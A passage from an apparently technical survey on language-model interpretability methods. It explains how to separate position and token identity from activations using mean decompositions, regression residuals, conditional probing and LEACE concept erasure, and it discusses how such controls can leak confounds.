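The layers add information about particular words as well as removing it. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) measured how much a word's representation depends on its word class and on the interaction between the class and the individual word. The interaction was nearly absent at layer 0 (0.0009 to 0.0088 across the models and word classes) and rose with depth to between 0.0455 and 0.2449. At the deepest layer, only a small fraction of it came from context. The rest is information the model has learned about the word itself. Subtracting a type mean removes this information, but subtracting a rescaled embedding would leave most of it in the residual.

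## Separating position from content

A lookup table of token means predicts the same activation for "the" at position 3 as for "the" at position 300. The model's activations differ between the two, so subtracting the token means leaves position effects in the residual. Controlling for position requires estimating its effect separately and deciding which kind of position matters for the claim.

### How position enters an activation

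GPT-2 stores one learned vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. Llama and most other recent models use rotary encodings, which leave the embedding unchanged. They rotate the vectors that attention compares by an angle proportional to each token's position, so the comparison depends on how far apart the two tokens are. BLOOM, an open multilingual model, lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to their distance.

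Position reaches the residual stream in these models too, because a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend to one token and the thousandth to a thousand, so the output of attention changes systematically along the text. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, showed that this restriction alone is enough to produce position information. They continued training several versions of the 1.1-billion-parameter model TinyLlama, three of them without position encoding. They then averaged the activations at each position over 32,000 texts and called each average a positional vector. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had clearly distinct positional vectors. By the seventh layer, the vectors differed across all positions.

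The later positions get their vectors from those first few tokens. Dong and colleagues tested this in a version without encodings that had full attention, where each token can attend to all earlier ones. When they deleted what tokens 1 to 4 contribute to attention, the cosine similarity between the positional vectors beyond position 256 and the originals fell to −0.16. Deleting the contribution of tokens 4 to 256 left it at 0.98. In the rotary version with full attention, deleting the first four tokens' contribution lowered the similarity only to 0.84, probably because the encoding supplies position again at every layer.

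### Outliers at the first token

In many models, a few dimensions of the first token's activation take extreme values that hardly change with the token. Later tokens also direct much of their attention to the first ones, which is called an attention sink. When Dong and colleagues removed the positional vectors from the vectors that attention compares, attention to the initial tokens dropped sharply, which suggests that the sink depends more on position than on the words there.

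An outlier at the first position can distort averages over a whole text. Suppose a text has 512 tokens, the first lies at a squared distance of 1,000 from the mean activation, and the others lie at a squared distance of 1. The first token then accounts for 1,000 of a total of 1,511, or 66% of the variance. A predictor that got this token right and output the mean for the other 511 would have an explained variance of 0.66. An SAE can raise its explained variance in the same way by devoting a latent to the first position. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a latent in GPT-2 small that takes large values only on the first token and fires weakly on later tokens with no evident pattern, probably through interference.

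Researchers usually drop the first position from the activations they analyse, as Song and Zhong (2024) did in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*. However, the first token has to stay in the model's input. Deleting the first four tokens' contribution to attention raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 6.06 to 11.98 in Dong and colleagues' full-attention rotary model, and from 7.56 to over 1,000 in the full-attention version without position encodings.

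### The mean-based decomposition

Song and Zhong split each activation into four parts. For the token at position $t$ of text $c$,

$$x_{c,t} = \bar{x} + p_t + q_c + r_{c,t},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean over all texts and positions. The position effect $p_t$ is the mean over all texts at position $t$, minus $\bar{x}$. The text effect $q_c$ is the mean over all positions in text $c$, minus $\bar{x}$. The remainder $r_{c,t}$ is whatever is left. Statisticians know this as a two-way analysis of variance, and here it applies to every dimension of the activation separately.

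Take one dimension, two texts and three positions:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Text effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 4 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Text B | 6 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| Position effect | +2 | −1 | −1 | mean 3 |

The mean of the six values is 3. The three positions average 5, 2 and 2, which gives position effects of +2, −1 and −1. The texts average 2 and 4, which gives text effects of −1 and +1. The mean, position effect and text effect add up to every value (for text B at position 1, 3 + 2 + 1 = 6), so the remainder is 0 everywhere. Subtracting the position effects leaves each text with the same value at all three positions.

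Now change the last value of text B from 3 to 9, as if the third token completed a phrase that the model recognises. The mean becomes 4, the position effects become +1, −2 and +1, and the text effects become −2 and +2. The remainder is no longer zero:

| Remainder | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Text B | −1 | −1 | +2 |

Position now has a different effect in each text, which statisticians call an interaction, and subtracting a single set of position effects from both texts cannot remove it. After the subtraction, position 3 still stands out in both rows, in opposite directions. Text A's original activations are the same as before, but its values after subtraction have changed because the unusual value in text B raised the mean that both texts share.

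With thousands of texts, one unusual value hardly moves the mean, so this spillover becomes negligible. An interaction between position and the kind of text remains if it is systematic, for instance if activations drift differently through code than through prose. Researchers who analyse a mixture of such texts should estimate position effects separately for each kind.

Position effects are much easier to estimate than token means. Every text supplies an activation at each early position, so no early position is rare. The table is also smaller. For a model with 4,096 dimensions, a table of 512 positions holds 2.1 million numbers, about a hundredth of the token table for Pythia-6.9B. The usual control subtracts only $\bar{x} + p_t$ and leaves in the text effect $q_c$, because it contains the topic. Song and Zhong found that text effects cluster by document.

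### The shape and size of the position part

Song and Zhong applied the decomposition to four pretrained models. The table gives their averages over layers for OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

| Model | Position encoding | Estimated dimensions of the position part | Relative size | Overlap with text effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Vector added at the input | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
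| BERT | Vector added at the input | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM (560 million parameters) | Distance penalty | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

In every language model the position effects occupy about ten dimensions and change smoothly from one position to the next, often along a spiral. In GPT-2, ten low-frequency waves along the text account for over 99% of the pattern of similarities between position effects. The shape persists when BLOOM is given random tokens, so it doesn't come from the words that typically open a text. In a small transformer that Song and Zhong trained only on addition, the position effects instead change abruptly from one position to the next.

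The relative size compares the spread of the position effects in their widest direction with the spread of the centred activations in theirs, so it is not a share of the variance. Suppose position has a variance of 1 along a single direction and content has a variance of 0.1 along each of 100 other directions. The relative size is 1, but position accounts for only 1 of 11 units of variance, or 9%. The figure also doesn't show how much layers differ. In GPT-2 the relative size stays above 0.97 up to layer 8 and falls to 0.08 at the output, so Song and Zhong left out the final layer. Position effects need a separate estimate at each layer, since GPT-2's activations after the first layer are nearly perpendicular to its input vectors.

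The overlap column gives the average cosine similarity between position effects and text effects, which would be about 0.1 for random vectors. The values for GPT-2 and BERT fit Song and Zhong's description of the two as nearly perpendicular, but those for BLOOM and Llama 2 are above the random level, and Llama 2 has a value of 0.32 on WikiText. Deleting the position dimensions would therefore remove some content from those models' activations, whereas subtracting $p_t$ only shifts all activations at a position by the same vector.

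The figures for Llama 2 may also still contain outliers. In its early layers, the position effects lie almost exactly along one line, and their relative size barely changes for ten layers. Song and Zhong dropped the first token, but extreme activations can also occur on early full stops and commas, in the same few dimensions. A handful of these at slightly different positions in each text would produce this pattern. Researchers should therefore also screen out activations with extremely large norms at other positions.

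### Positional vectors beyond the training length

Dong and colleagues used the same averages to study texts longer than a model's context window, the maximum length it was trained on. Their models had a window of 2,048 tokens. On a collection of books, the perplexity of the rotary version with full attention rose from 10.2 at 2,048 tokens to over 1,000 at 4,096. Its positional vectors changed rapidly beyond the window and no longer resembled those inside it. Perplexity stayed stable only in the two versions whose positional vectors stayed similar. Both versions let each token attend to only a limited number of preceding tokens.

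To test whether the vectors caused the failure, the researchers took the full-attention version without encodings. At layer 4, they subtracted the positional vector from every token except the first four and added one from a stretched copy of the model's learned vectors. Perplexity at 4,096 tokens fell from over 1,000 to 15.6. The model evidently uses this part of the activation, although the evidence comes mainly from small models that the researchers trained themselves.

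A table of position effects estimated from short texts has no entries for later positions, and extrapolating to them would be unreliable. The texts used to estimate the effects should be at least as long as the texts being analysed.

### Positional latents in sparse autoencoders

SAEs spend part of their dictionary on position. The clearest case is the input to GPT-2 small's first layer, where the activation is exactly the token embedding plus the position vector. The research note *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (2024) examined an SAE with 24,576 latents there. It computed each latent's strength for every combination of token and position, and gave latent $i$ the score

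$$s_i = \max_t \;\underset{v}{\mathrm{mean}}\; f_i(v, t),$$

the highest average strength over all token types $v$ at any position $t$. A latent that fires only on "the" scores close to zero, because it is silent for nearly every other type. About 50 latents had high scores, and they were almost entirely separate from those that respond to particular tokens. Each covered a range of positions, except that the first few positions had latents of their own.

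The SAE was trained on only the first 128 positions. At later positions, its reconstruction error rose sharply and the positional latents fired as if the token were much earlier in the text. Some token latents also failed, including one for arrows such as "->" that fired on "leep". An SAE for a model with learned position vectors is therefore reliable only up to the context length it was trained on. SAEs on Pythia, which uses rotary encodings, don't seem to have this problem.

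Attention mixes position with content in later layers, so latents there need a different test. A researcher can compute how much of the variance in each latent's activation strength is explained by position. A latent with a share near 1 is positional, and one with an intermediate share mixes position with something else.

Positional latents are often among the most active in the dictionary. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* found that the two densest latents were always the same in SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. One fires on about 40% of tokens and is stronger later in the text, and the other fires on about 35% and is stronger earlier. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) mapped the latents of two layer 6 SAEs by similarity, one ordinary and one trained to preserve the model's output. A region with many latents for late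 positions held 91 latents from the ordinary SAE and 18 from the other. Ordinary SAEs may therefore represent position in more detail than the model's predictions require, but the study did not rule out positional latents elsewhere on the map.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looked for latents that track position in Gemma 2 2B, among those that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Using 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens, they projected the residual stream onto each latent's direction and computed the rank correlation between this projection and the distance from the start of the text, from the last newline and from the last full stop. They classified a latent as positional if any of these correlations was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Latents that tracked distance within a sentence or paragraph were common before layer 10, while those that tracked distance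 from the start of the text occurred throughout the model.

Full stops and newlines tend to occur together, so a latent that correlates with distance from one also correlates with distance from the other. Sun and colleagues found that the paragraph latents did not respond to newlines added only for formatting. These latents appear to track real paragraph breaks, which the model must have learned to recognise. Subtracting the average activation for each distance from the last newline would remove part of this learned feature.

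### Four kinds of position and length

| Quantity | How to compute it | A label it can predict |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute position | Tokens since the start of the text | First or repeated mention of a name |
| Position in the sentence | Tokens since the last sentence boundary | Subject or object |
| Relative position | Absolute position divided by length | Type of reasoning step |
| Length | Tokens in the whole text | Correct or incorrect answer |

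Names are more often new near the start of a text, and English subjects usually come before the verb. Jeong and colleagues showed with a position-only classifier that relative position separates reasoning steps. Length can also predict correctness. If correct answers average 300 tokens and incorrect ones 400, and both lengths are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100, length alone predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.76.

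At the last token of a text, absolute position equals length. Researchers often probe that token to classify a whole answer, so length can affect the probe's output through the position part of the activation. Averaging activations over the text doesn't prevent this. If the position effect in some direction grows by 0.01 per token, its average is about 0.5 in a text of 100 tokens and 1.5 in a text of 300.

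Removing the effect of one kind of position can leave the effects of others. Token 100 may be the last token of a short solution or fall in the first fifth of a long one, but the decomposition subtracts the same $p_{100}$ from both. Sentences begin at different points in different texts, so the effects of sentence position largely cancel in $p_t$ and remain after the subtraction. Removing them requires a separate set of means, one for each distance from the last sentence boundary. Sentence position matters particularly in studies that use activations to predict brain responses, which a later section covers.

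### Choosing a control for position

Subtracting position means suits analyses that have no labels, such as training an SAE or comparing activations by similarity. However, it can also remove part of a concept's signal when the concept is more common at some positions. Suppose a concept adds 1 to some dimension, position has no effect, and the concept is present in 80% of early tokens and 20% of late ones. The position means are then 0.8 and 0.2. After subtraction, tokens with the concept average 0.32 and tokens without it average −0.32, so the difference between them has shrunk from 1 to 0.64. Estimating the means on texts where the concept is equally common at all positions avoids this.

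With labelled data, a researcher can instead include position as a covariate in a regression, estimating the effects of the label and position together. In this example, this regression recovers the full difference of 1. Position should enter as several smooth functions, because position effects are curved and a single linear term can fit only a straight line. Ten low-frequency cosine waves describe GPT-2's position effects almost completely, so about ten should be enough for a similar model. The regression still assumes that position has the same effect in every kind of text.

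Jeong and colleagues compared examples only within position bins, which avoids that assumption but leaves fewer examples for each comparison. Activations change fastest near the start of a text, so bins that get wider with position (2–4, 5–8, 9–16 and so on) control for absolute position better than bins of equal width. If the confound is text length, the bins have to group whole texts by length.

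### Position as the object of study

Some claims are about position itself, so controlling for position would remove the finding. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains, compare this with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. The researchers rewrapped prose to line widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted newlines in the right places with high probability.

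A linear probe after layer 1 predicted the number of characters since the last newline with an $R^2$ (explained variance) of 0.985. Averaging the layer-2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 gave 150 vectors along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Deleting these dimensions substantially worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a newline. Subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a newline.

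The subtraction in that test is the same operation as a control for position. Subtracting the mean for each character count from every activation would erase the finding, since the curve consists of exactly those means. Subtracting the mean for each absolute position would remove less of it, because texts with different line widths are at different points in their lines at the same token position. In the first line, however, character count and absolute position rise together.

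Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, found a similar curve in the open model Llama-3.1-8B. The character count was easiest to read at layer 5, with an $R^2$ of 0.86, and the average activations followed a helix in three dimensions. Deleting those dimensions greatly increased the error in placing line breaks, while deleting three random dimensions had little effect. This comparison is weak because three random directions out of 4,096 contain very little of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues' result is more specific, because the damage in their experiment was confined to newlines.

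Todd and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on the correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3. Copying only the helix coordinates from the fine-tuned model into the original reduced the error only to 12.9, so the training must also have changed something outside the helix that matters for line breaks.

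Studies of counting need additional controls because one measure of position can often be predicted from another. Suppose token lengths are independent, with a mean of five characters and a standard deviation of 2.5. The number of tokens since the last newline would then explain about 95% of the variance in character counts between 1 and 150. An $R^2$ of 0.985 is a modest gain over that baseline, and 0.86 is no evidence that a model counts characters. A fairer test compares positions with the same number of tokens since the newline but different numbers of characters.

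## Subtracting, conditioning and erasing

A researcher who can predict part of an activation from the token and its position can use the prediction in three ways. Subtracting it leaves a residual to analyse. Conditioning gives the probe the input statistics alongside the unchanged activation, so that the analysis measures only what the activation adds to them. Erasing applies one fixed map to every activation, chosen so that a classifier can no longer predict the confound from the result. In ordinary linear regression, subtracting and conditioning give the same answer. They can differ when the probe is nonlinear or has a penalty on its weights, which is true of most probes on language models.

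### Subtraction and the Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem

Put the activations in a matrix $X$ with one row per token, the labels in a vector $y$, and the input statistics in a matrix $Z$. For token identity, $Z$ has one column per token type, with a 1 in the rows where that type occurs. A single regression can estimate the effects of both:

$$y = X\beta + Z\gamma + \varepsilon.$$

The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell theorem, a standard result in econometrics, states that a researcher can get the same $\beta$ in steps. Regress every column of $X$ on $Z$ and keep the residuals, do the same with $y$, then regress the label residuals on the activation residuals. The matrix $M = I - Z(Z^\top Z)^{+}Z^\top$ (where $^{+}$ marks a generalised inverse) turns any column into its residual after a regression on $Z$, so in symbols

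$$\hat\beta = (X^\top M X)^{-1} X^\top M y.$$

The proof starts from the joint regression, $y = X\hat\beta + Z\hat\gamma + e$, where the error $e$ is perpendicular to every column of $X$ and $Z$. Multiplying by $M$ removes the $Z$ term and leaves $e$ unchanged, so $My = MX\hat\beta + e$. Since $e$ is also perpendicular to the columns of $MX$, $\hat\beta$ is the least-squares solution when regressing $My$ on $MX$.

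With token identity in $Z$, taking residuals means subtracting each type's mean. Take two words, each with two occurrences, and a sentiment rating for each occurrence:

| Occurrence | Activation | Rating | Activation minus word mean | Rating minus word mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "fine", first | 1 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 |
| "fine", second | 3 | 3 | +1 | +0.5 |
| "sick", first | 5 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| "sick", second | 7 | 1 | +1 | +0.5 |

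A regression that ignores the words has a slope of −0.3, so a higher activation seems to go with a lower rating. The regression on the residuals has a slope of +0.5, and so does a joint regression with one column per word. Subtracting the word means only from the activations still gives +0.5, but subtracting them only from the ratings gives +0.1. A researcher therefore has to subtract the means from the activations to get the same slope as the joint regression.

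Leaving the labels unadjusted does change the explained variance. The activation residuals account for all the variation in rating within each word, but only 20% of the total variation, because most of the variation is between words. A low score on the original labels is therefore weak evidence that the activation adds little.

### Where the theorem fails

Probes on thousands of dimensions usually need a ridge penalty. If it applies only to $\beta$, the theorem still holds, because solving for $\gamma$ first leaves $\lVert M(y - X\beta)\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$ to minimise, which is ridge regression on the residuals with the same penalty. The theorem fails if a penalty $\mu$ also applies to $\gamma$, as in software that penalises every column alike.

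The procedures differ in how they treat the average prediction error $y - X\beta$ over the $n$ occurrences of a token type. In the theorem, this average does not affect $\beta$. The joint ridge regression weights the square of the average by $\mu/(n+\mu)$, while subtracting ridge predictions before fitting the probe weights it by $\mu^2/(n+\mu)^2$. For a type with $n = \mu$, the weights are one half and one quarter. Differences between tokens therefore still influence the probe in both ridge procedures.

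The shrunken means from an earlier section are ridge predictions of this kind, and a shrinkage weight of 0.33 leaves two thirds of a rare token's estimated deviation in the residual. To use a penalised probe without this problem, a researcher can subtract plain means and penalise only the probe on the residuals.

Fitting the pieces separately also breaks the equivalence. The theorem assumes that the means and the regression use the same rows, so if the token means come from other text, a type's residuals don't average exactly to zero in the text under study. Subtracting token means and then position means causes the same problem. For example, "Once" occurs mostly near the start of texts, so subtracting the position means shifts its average away from zero again. Putting the token and position columns into $Z$ together solves this, as does repeating the two subtractions until the values stop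 changing.

The theorem gives no guarantee for nonlinear probes. Its proof relies on least squares, so it doesn't exactly cover even logistic regression. A multilayer probe can combine the token with the context and can recover the token from properties of the residuals other than their mean.

### Conditioning on a baseline

Conditional probing works with any kind of probe, because it never alters the activation. With $B$ for the baseline and $\phi(X)$ for the activation, Hewitt and colleagues compute the difference

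$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi(X)]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}]),$$

where Perf is a probe's score on test data, the semicolon joins two vectors, and the zeros take the activation's place. If the score is the negative log-loss, this difference estimates an amount of information that the probe can use. For a chosen family of probes $\mathcal{V}$, such as linear classifiers, let

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[R](Y)\big]$$

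be the lowest loss that any probe in the family can reach when it predicts the label $Y$ from $R$. The usable information in $R$ is the amount by which $R$ lowers this loss compared with no input. Mutual information, the more familiar quantity, ignores how hard the information is to extract. A map that gives every sentence its own integer has as much mutual information with any property as BERT's activations do, but no linear probe could do much with the integer.

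In these terms, the plain difference of scores (baselined probing) and the conditional one are

$$\text{baselined} = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \phi(X)),$$
$$\text{conditional} = H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, \phi(X)).$$

Subtracting the first from the second leaves $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \phi(X)) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid B, \phi(X))$, which is how much the baseline would help a probe that already has the activation. This penalty made a plain difference misleading in the earlier part-of-speech example.

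Hewitt and colleagues measured both quantities with linear probes on ELMo, which has two contextual layers above a layer of fixed word vectors. The fixed vectors served as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| Property | Baselined, layer 1 | Baselined, layer 2 | Conditional, layer 1 | Conditional, layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
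| Named entities | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

For part of speech, the penalty is 0.02 bits at layer 1 and 0.04 bits at layer 2. Half of the apparent 0.04-bit gap between the layers therefore came from layer 2 having lost more of what the word alone reveals. Layer 1 still holds slightly more syntactic information, by 0.02 bits.

In theory the conditional figure can't be lower than the baselined one, but for sentiment at layer 1 it is 0.01 bits lower. This discrepancy could come from rounding or imperfect training, and it suggests that differences of 0.01 bits are weak evidence.

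In RoBERTa, which has twelve contextual layers, baselined scores for part of speech decline in the later layers. Information beyond the embedding persists much deeper, so the later layers are losing information that the embedding already supplied. For dependency labels, conditioning reduces the differences between layers, and for named entities and sentiment it hardly changes the results. Conditioning matters most for properties that the word itself largely determines.

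The choice of $B$ decides how strict the test is. Hewitt and colleagues used embeddings, and a linear probe on 768-dimensional embeddings can't store an arbitrary label for each of 50,000 token types. Whatever the probe fails to extract from the embedding may count as the activation's contribution. The label lookup table from the section on baselines is a stricter choice. A researcher can build it into the probe:

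$$p(y \mid v, x) \propto p_{\text{table}}(y \mid v)\; e^{\,a_y \cdot x + b_y}.$$

Training adjusts only $a_y$ and $b_y$. If the activation adds no information beyond the table, the best weights are zero and the loss equals the table's. In the earlier example, the table gave "walk" a 0.68 probability of being a verb. If the activation raises the score for "verb" by 1 relative to the alternatives, the probability becomes 0.85. The table has to come from text the probe isn't trained on, because it fits the text it was built on too well and the probe would learn to rely on it too much.

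### Erasing a concept with LEACE

Subtraction requires the confound's value for every activation, whereas erasure requires it only to fit the map, which can then be applied to activations without labels, including those inside a running model. *LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure, which prevents linear classifiers from detecting the confound while changing the activations as little as possible.

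They first proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess under any convex loss, such as log-loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are sufficient because averaging predictions within a class never increases a convex loss. A linear classifier's average prediction for a class is its prediction at the class mean, so it does no better on the activations than it would if each one were replaced by its class mean. If the class means are equal, it would then make the same prediction for every example.

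For a concept $Z$ with one column per class, the eraser is

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W (x - \mathbb{E}[X]),$$

where $W$ rescales the activations to have equal variance in every direction, and $P$ projects onto the directions in which the rescaled activations covary with $Z$. The formula finds the part of the activation that covaries with the concept, converts it back to the original scale and subtracts it.

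The rescaling lets LEACE keep more of the activation than an ordinary deletion would. Suppose $X_1$ and $Z$ are independent and each is −1 or +1, and $X_2 = X_1 + Z$. Only $X_2$ covaries with $Z$, and deleting it removes the information about $Z$ with an average squared change of 2 to the activation. LEACE instead replaces $X_2$ with $X_1$, which also removes that information but with an average squared change of only 1.

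Erasing a concept with $k$ classes removes at most $k-1$ dimensions. Erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT removed 17. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes its directions. It deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still do better afterwards than always guessing the most common tag.

Belrose and colleagues also erased part of speech from the input to every layer while the models ran, fitting the erasers in layer order because each erasure changes what later layers receive. In LLaMA-7B, LEACE raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. An eraser that didn't adjust for correlations between dimensions raised it to 3.24, so the apparent importance of a concept depends heavily on the eraser. In Pythia-6.9B, LEACE raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57, above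 the 2.66 of a predictor that uses only token frequencies, which suggests that the edit disrupted more than the model's use of part of speech.

### Why projection can't remove token identity

LEACE is unsuitable for token identity because there are more token types than dimensions. Belrose and colleagues showed that a map of the form $r(x) = Px + b$ hides $Z$ from linear classifiers if and only if $P\Sigma_{XZ} = 0$, where $\Sigma_{XZ}$ holds the covariances between activations and class indicators. They don't apply this to tokens, but the consequence is direct. The column of $\Sigma_{XZ}$ for token type $v$ is

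$$p_v\,(\mu_v - \bar{x}),$$

the type's frequency times its mean's distance from the overall mean. $P$ therefore has to send all these differences to zero. With $V$ types, up to $V-1$ of them can be linearly independent. If they span all $d$ dimensions, the only solution is $P = 0$, and every activation becomes the same constant. In Pythia-6.9B, 4,097 token types with means in general position would be enough, and the vocabulary has about 50,000. Means estimated from real text contain sampling noise, which makes it practically certain that they fill the space.

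In a two-dimensional example, three equally common token types have means $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$, and the context adds $(0.5,-0.5)$ to half the occurrences of each type and subtracts it from the other half. The differences between the means span the plane, so a projection that makes the means coincide removes everything, including the context. Subtracting each type's own mean leaves $(0.5,-0.5)$ or $(-0.5,0.5)$, so the context can still be read perfectly.

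The theorem does not apply to subtraction, because the result of subtracting depends on the token as well as on $x$. Belrose and colleagues showed that when the class of every example is known, the closest vector to the activation that has no covariance with the class is the least-squares residual plus a constant. For tokens, this is the activation minus the mean for its token type, plus the overall mean. Researchers always know the token, so they can use this version, which hides token identity from linear classifiers just as well and keeps all the variation within each type.

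A compromise is to delete only the few hundred directions along which the mean activations of token types vary most. This removes much of the variance between tokens, but a linear readout could probably still identify the token from the small component that remains.

### Token identity that survives subtraction

Subtracting each type's mean makes the averages equal but leaves the rest of each distribution unchanged. A word with a nearly fixed context, such as "Angeles", has short residuals, while "the" has longer ones because its contexts vary more. Suppose that in one dimension the residuals have a standard deviation of 0.1 for "Angeles" and 1 for "the". With enough data, a logistic regression gives both words equal probability everywhere, but a probe that predicts "Angeles" whenever the value lies within 0.22 of zero is right about 90% of the time.

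Across thousands of dimensions, much smaller differences in spread add up to enough to identify a token reliably, and tokens also differ in the directions along which their residuals vary. Scaling every residual to length 1 hides only differences in overall length. Equalising the full covariance matrices for Pythia-6.9B would need at least 4,096 occurrences of each token type, and about 21 types occur that often in a corpus of 1 million tokens with the word frequencies assumed earlier. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can hide a concept from nonlinear classifiers in general without destroying other information. Researchers who train a nonlinear probe on residuals should therefore also train one to predict the token, and report how well it does.

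### Confounds within each label

A confound can also stay readable within each class of the label after an eraser has removed it overall. He, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that this is unavoidable when the confound and the label are associated. Let $Z$ mark reviews that contain some word and $W$ mark positive reviews. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of positive reviews among those with the word, and $\pi_0$ the share among those without it.

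Suppose an eraser has hidden the word within each label, so that positive reviews have the mean $m_1$ and negative ones $m_0$, with or without the word. The average over reviews with the word minus the average over the others is then

$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

To hide the word overall as well, this has to be zero. That requires either that the word and the label aren't associated, or that $m_1 = m_0$, in which case a linear probe can no longer detect sentiment.

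Suppose that $\pi_1 = 0.8$ and $\pi_0 = 0.2$, and that positive and negative reviews differ by 1 along some direction. To hide the word in the pooled data while preserving that difference, an eraser has to place reviews containing the word 0.6 below other reviews with the same label. The word can then still be detected among the positive reviews alone.

He and colleagues found this pattern after applying LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes. The discrepancy between pooled and within-label tests was larger for more strongly associated pairs. In chest X-rays, they tried to infer from the erased activations whether a patient had a chest tube, which is strongly associated with the diagnosis. Across all patients, these predictions did worse than guesses based on the diagnosis alone, which would normally be taken to mean that the erasure had worked. Among patients with the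 same diagnosis, however, the tube was still detectable.

A variant of LEACE that equalises the means within each diagnosis recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy lost with LEACE. Its leakage stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's, so the advantage the study established is in accuracy. These results are for images, but the proof applies to any vectors.

For text, it is better to test for the confound separately within each label. In a pooled test, the label alone predicts the word with an AUROC of $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|\pi_1 - \pi_0|$, or 0.8 in the example, so a probe's score should be compared with that value. If a probe on the activations scores higher, the activations contain information about the word beyond the label, but a lower score doesn't rule this out.

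### Leakage that the control introduces

Subtracting means can also add information that the activations never had. This happens most simply when the means are estimated on all the data before it is split into training and test sets. If a token type occurs twice, its two residuals are exact opposites, $r$ and $-r$. Suppose one is in the training set and the other is in the test set. If both have the same label, the probe learns to associate $r$ with that label and is then tested on $-r$, so it tends to be wrong. If the labels differ, it tends to be right. When a type occurs $n$ times and its activations are unrelated, any two of its residuals have a correlation of $-1/(n-1)$, so the bias is smaller for common types.

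Brain researchers face the same design problem. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) note in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data* that accurate decoding does not show which source of information drives it. In *Family lexicon*, a study of how brains respond to the names of familiar people and places, the researchers took the usual precaution of fitting a regression from name length to the brain data on only the training set of each split, then using the residuals for both sets. For token means, it is safer still to estimate them on separate text or by cross-fitting.

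Even when it is fitted only on the training data, a regression that removes a confound can leak information about that confound into the features. Hamdan, Love and colleagues (2023), in *Confound-leakage*, used linear regression to remove a confound from the input features, then made predictions with a nonlinear model. As a worst case, they used the label itself as the confound. In data on bank customers, a small decision tree predicted who would take up a deposit with an AUROC of 0.75, which rose to 0.98 after the label was regressed out of the features. They then shuffled each feature across customers, which destroyed any real relation to the label. The tree scored 0.48 on the shuffled features and 0.99 after the same regression, so the regression itself must have added information about the label.

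The mechanism is easy to reproduce with a feature that is always 0 or 1. If its average is 0.50 in one group and 0.52 in the other, subtracting each group's average turns the first group's values into −0.50 and 0.50 and the second group's into −0.52 and 0.48. Three thresholds on the new values now identify the group perfectly, although the original feature contained almost no information about it.

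Subtracting a latent's mean for each token type can reveal the token, because SAE latents are exactly zero on most tokens. Wherever the latent is zero on a token of type $v$, subtracting its mean $\mu_v$ gives $-\mu_v$. If the latent averages 0.30 on "the" and 0.02 on "of", its zeros become −0.30 and −0.02, and a decision tree can use these values to identify the word. Residual stream activations are less exposed to this problem because they take many different values. For SAE latents, conditioning on the token is a better way to control for it.

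Regressing a variable out of skewed features can also leak information about that variable into them. In a simulation with 100 skewed features unrelated to a random target, a random forest explained 23% of the target's variance after the target was regressed out of the features. With normally distributed features it explained none. The effect grew with the number of features, which is a concern for activations with thousands of dimensions and a few extreme ones. Hamdan and colleagues found no such leakage with linear models, whose performance fell after the regression, as it should.

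The problem also appeared with realistic confounds. Hamdan and colleagues predicted attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder from 6,016 speech features of 126 people. The AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 after they removed age, sex, education and a depression score, and to 0.91 when they removed only the depression score. With shuffled features, the AUROC was still 0.84.

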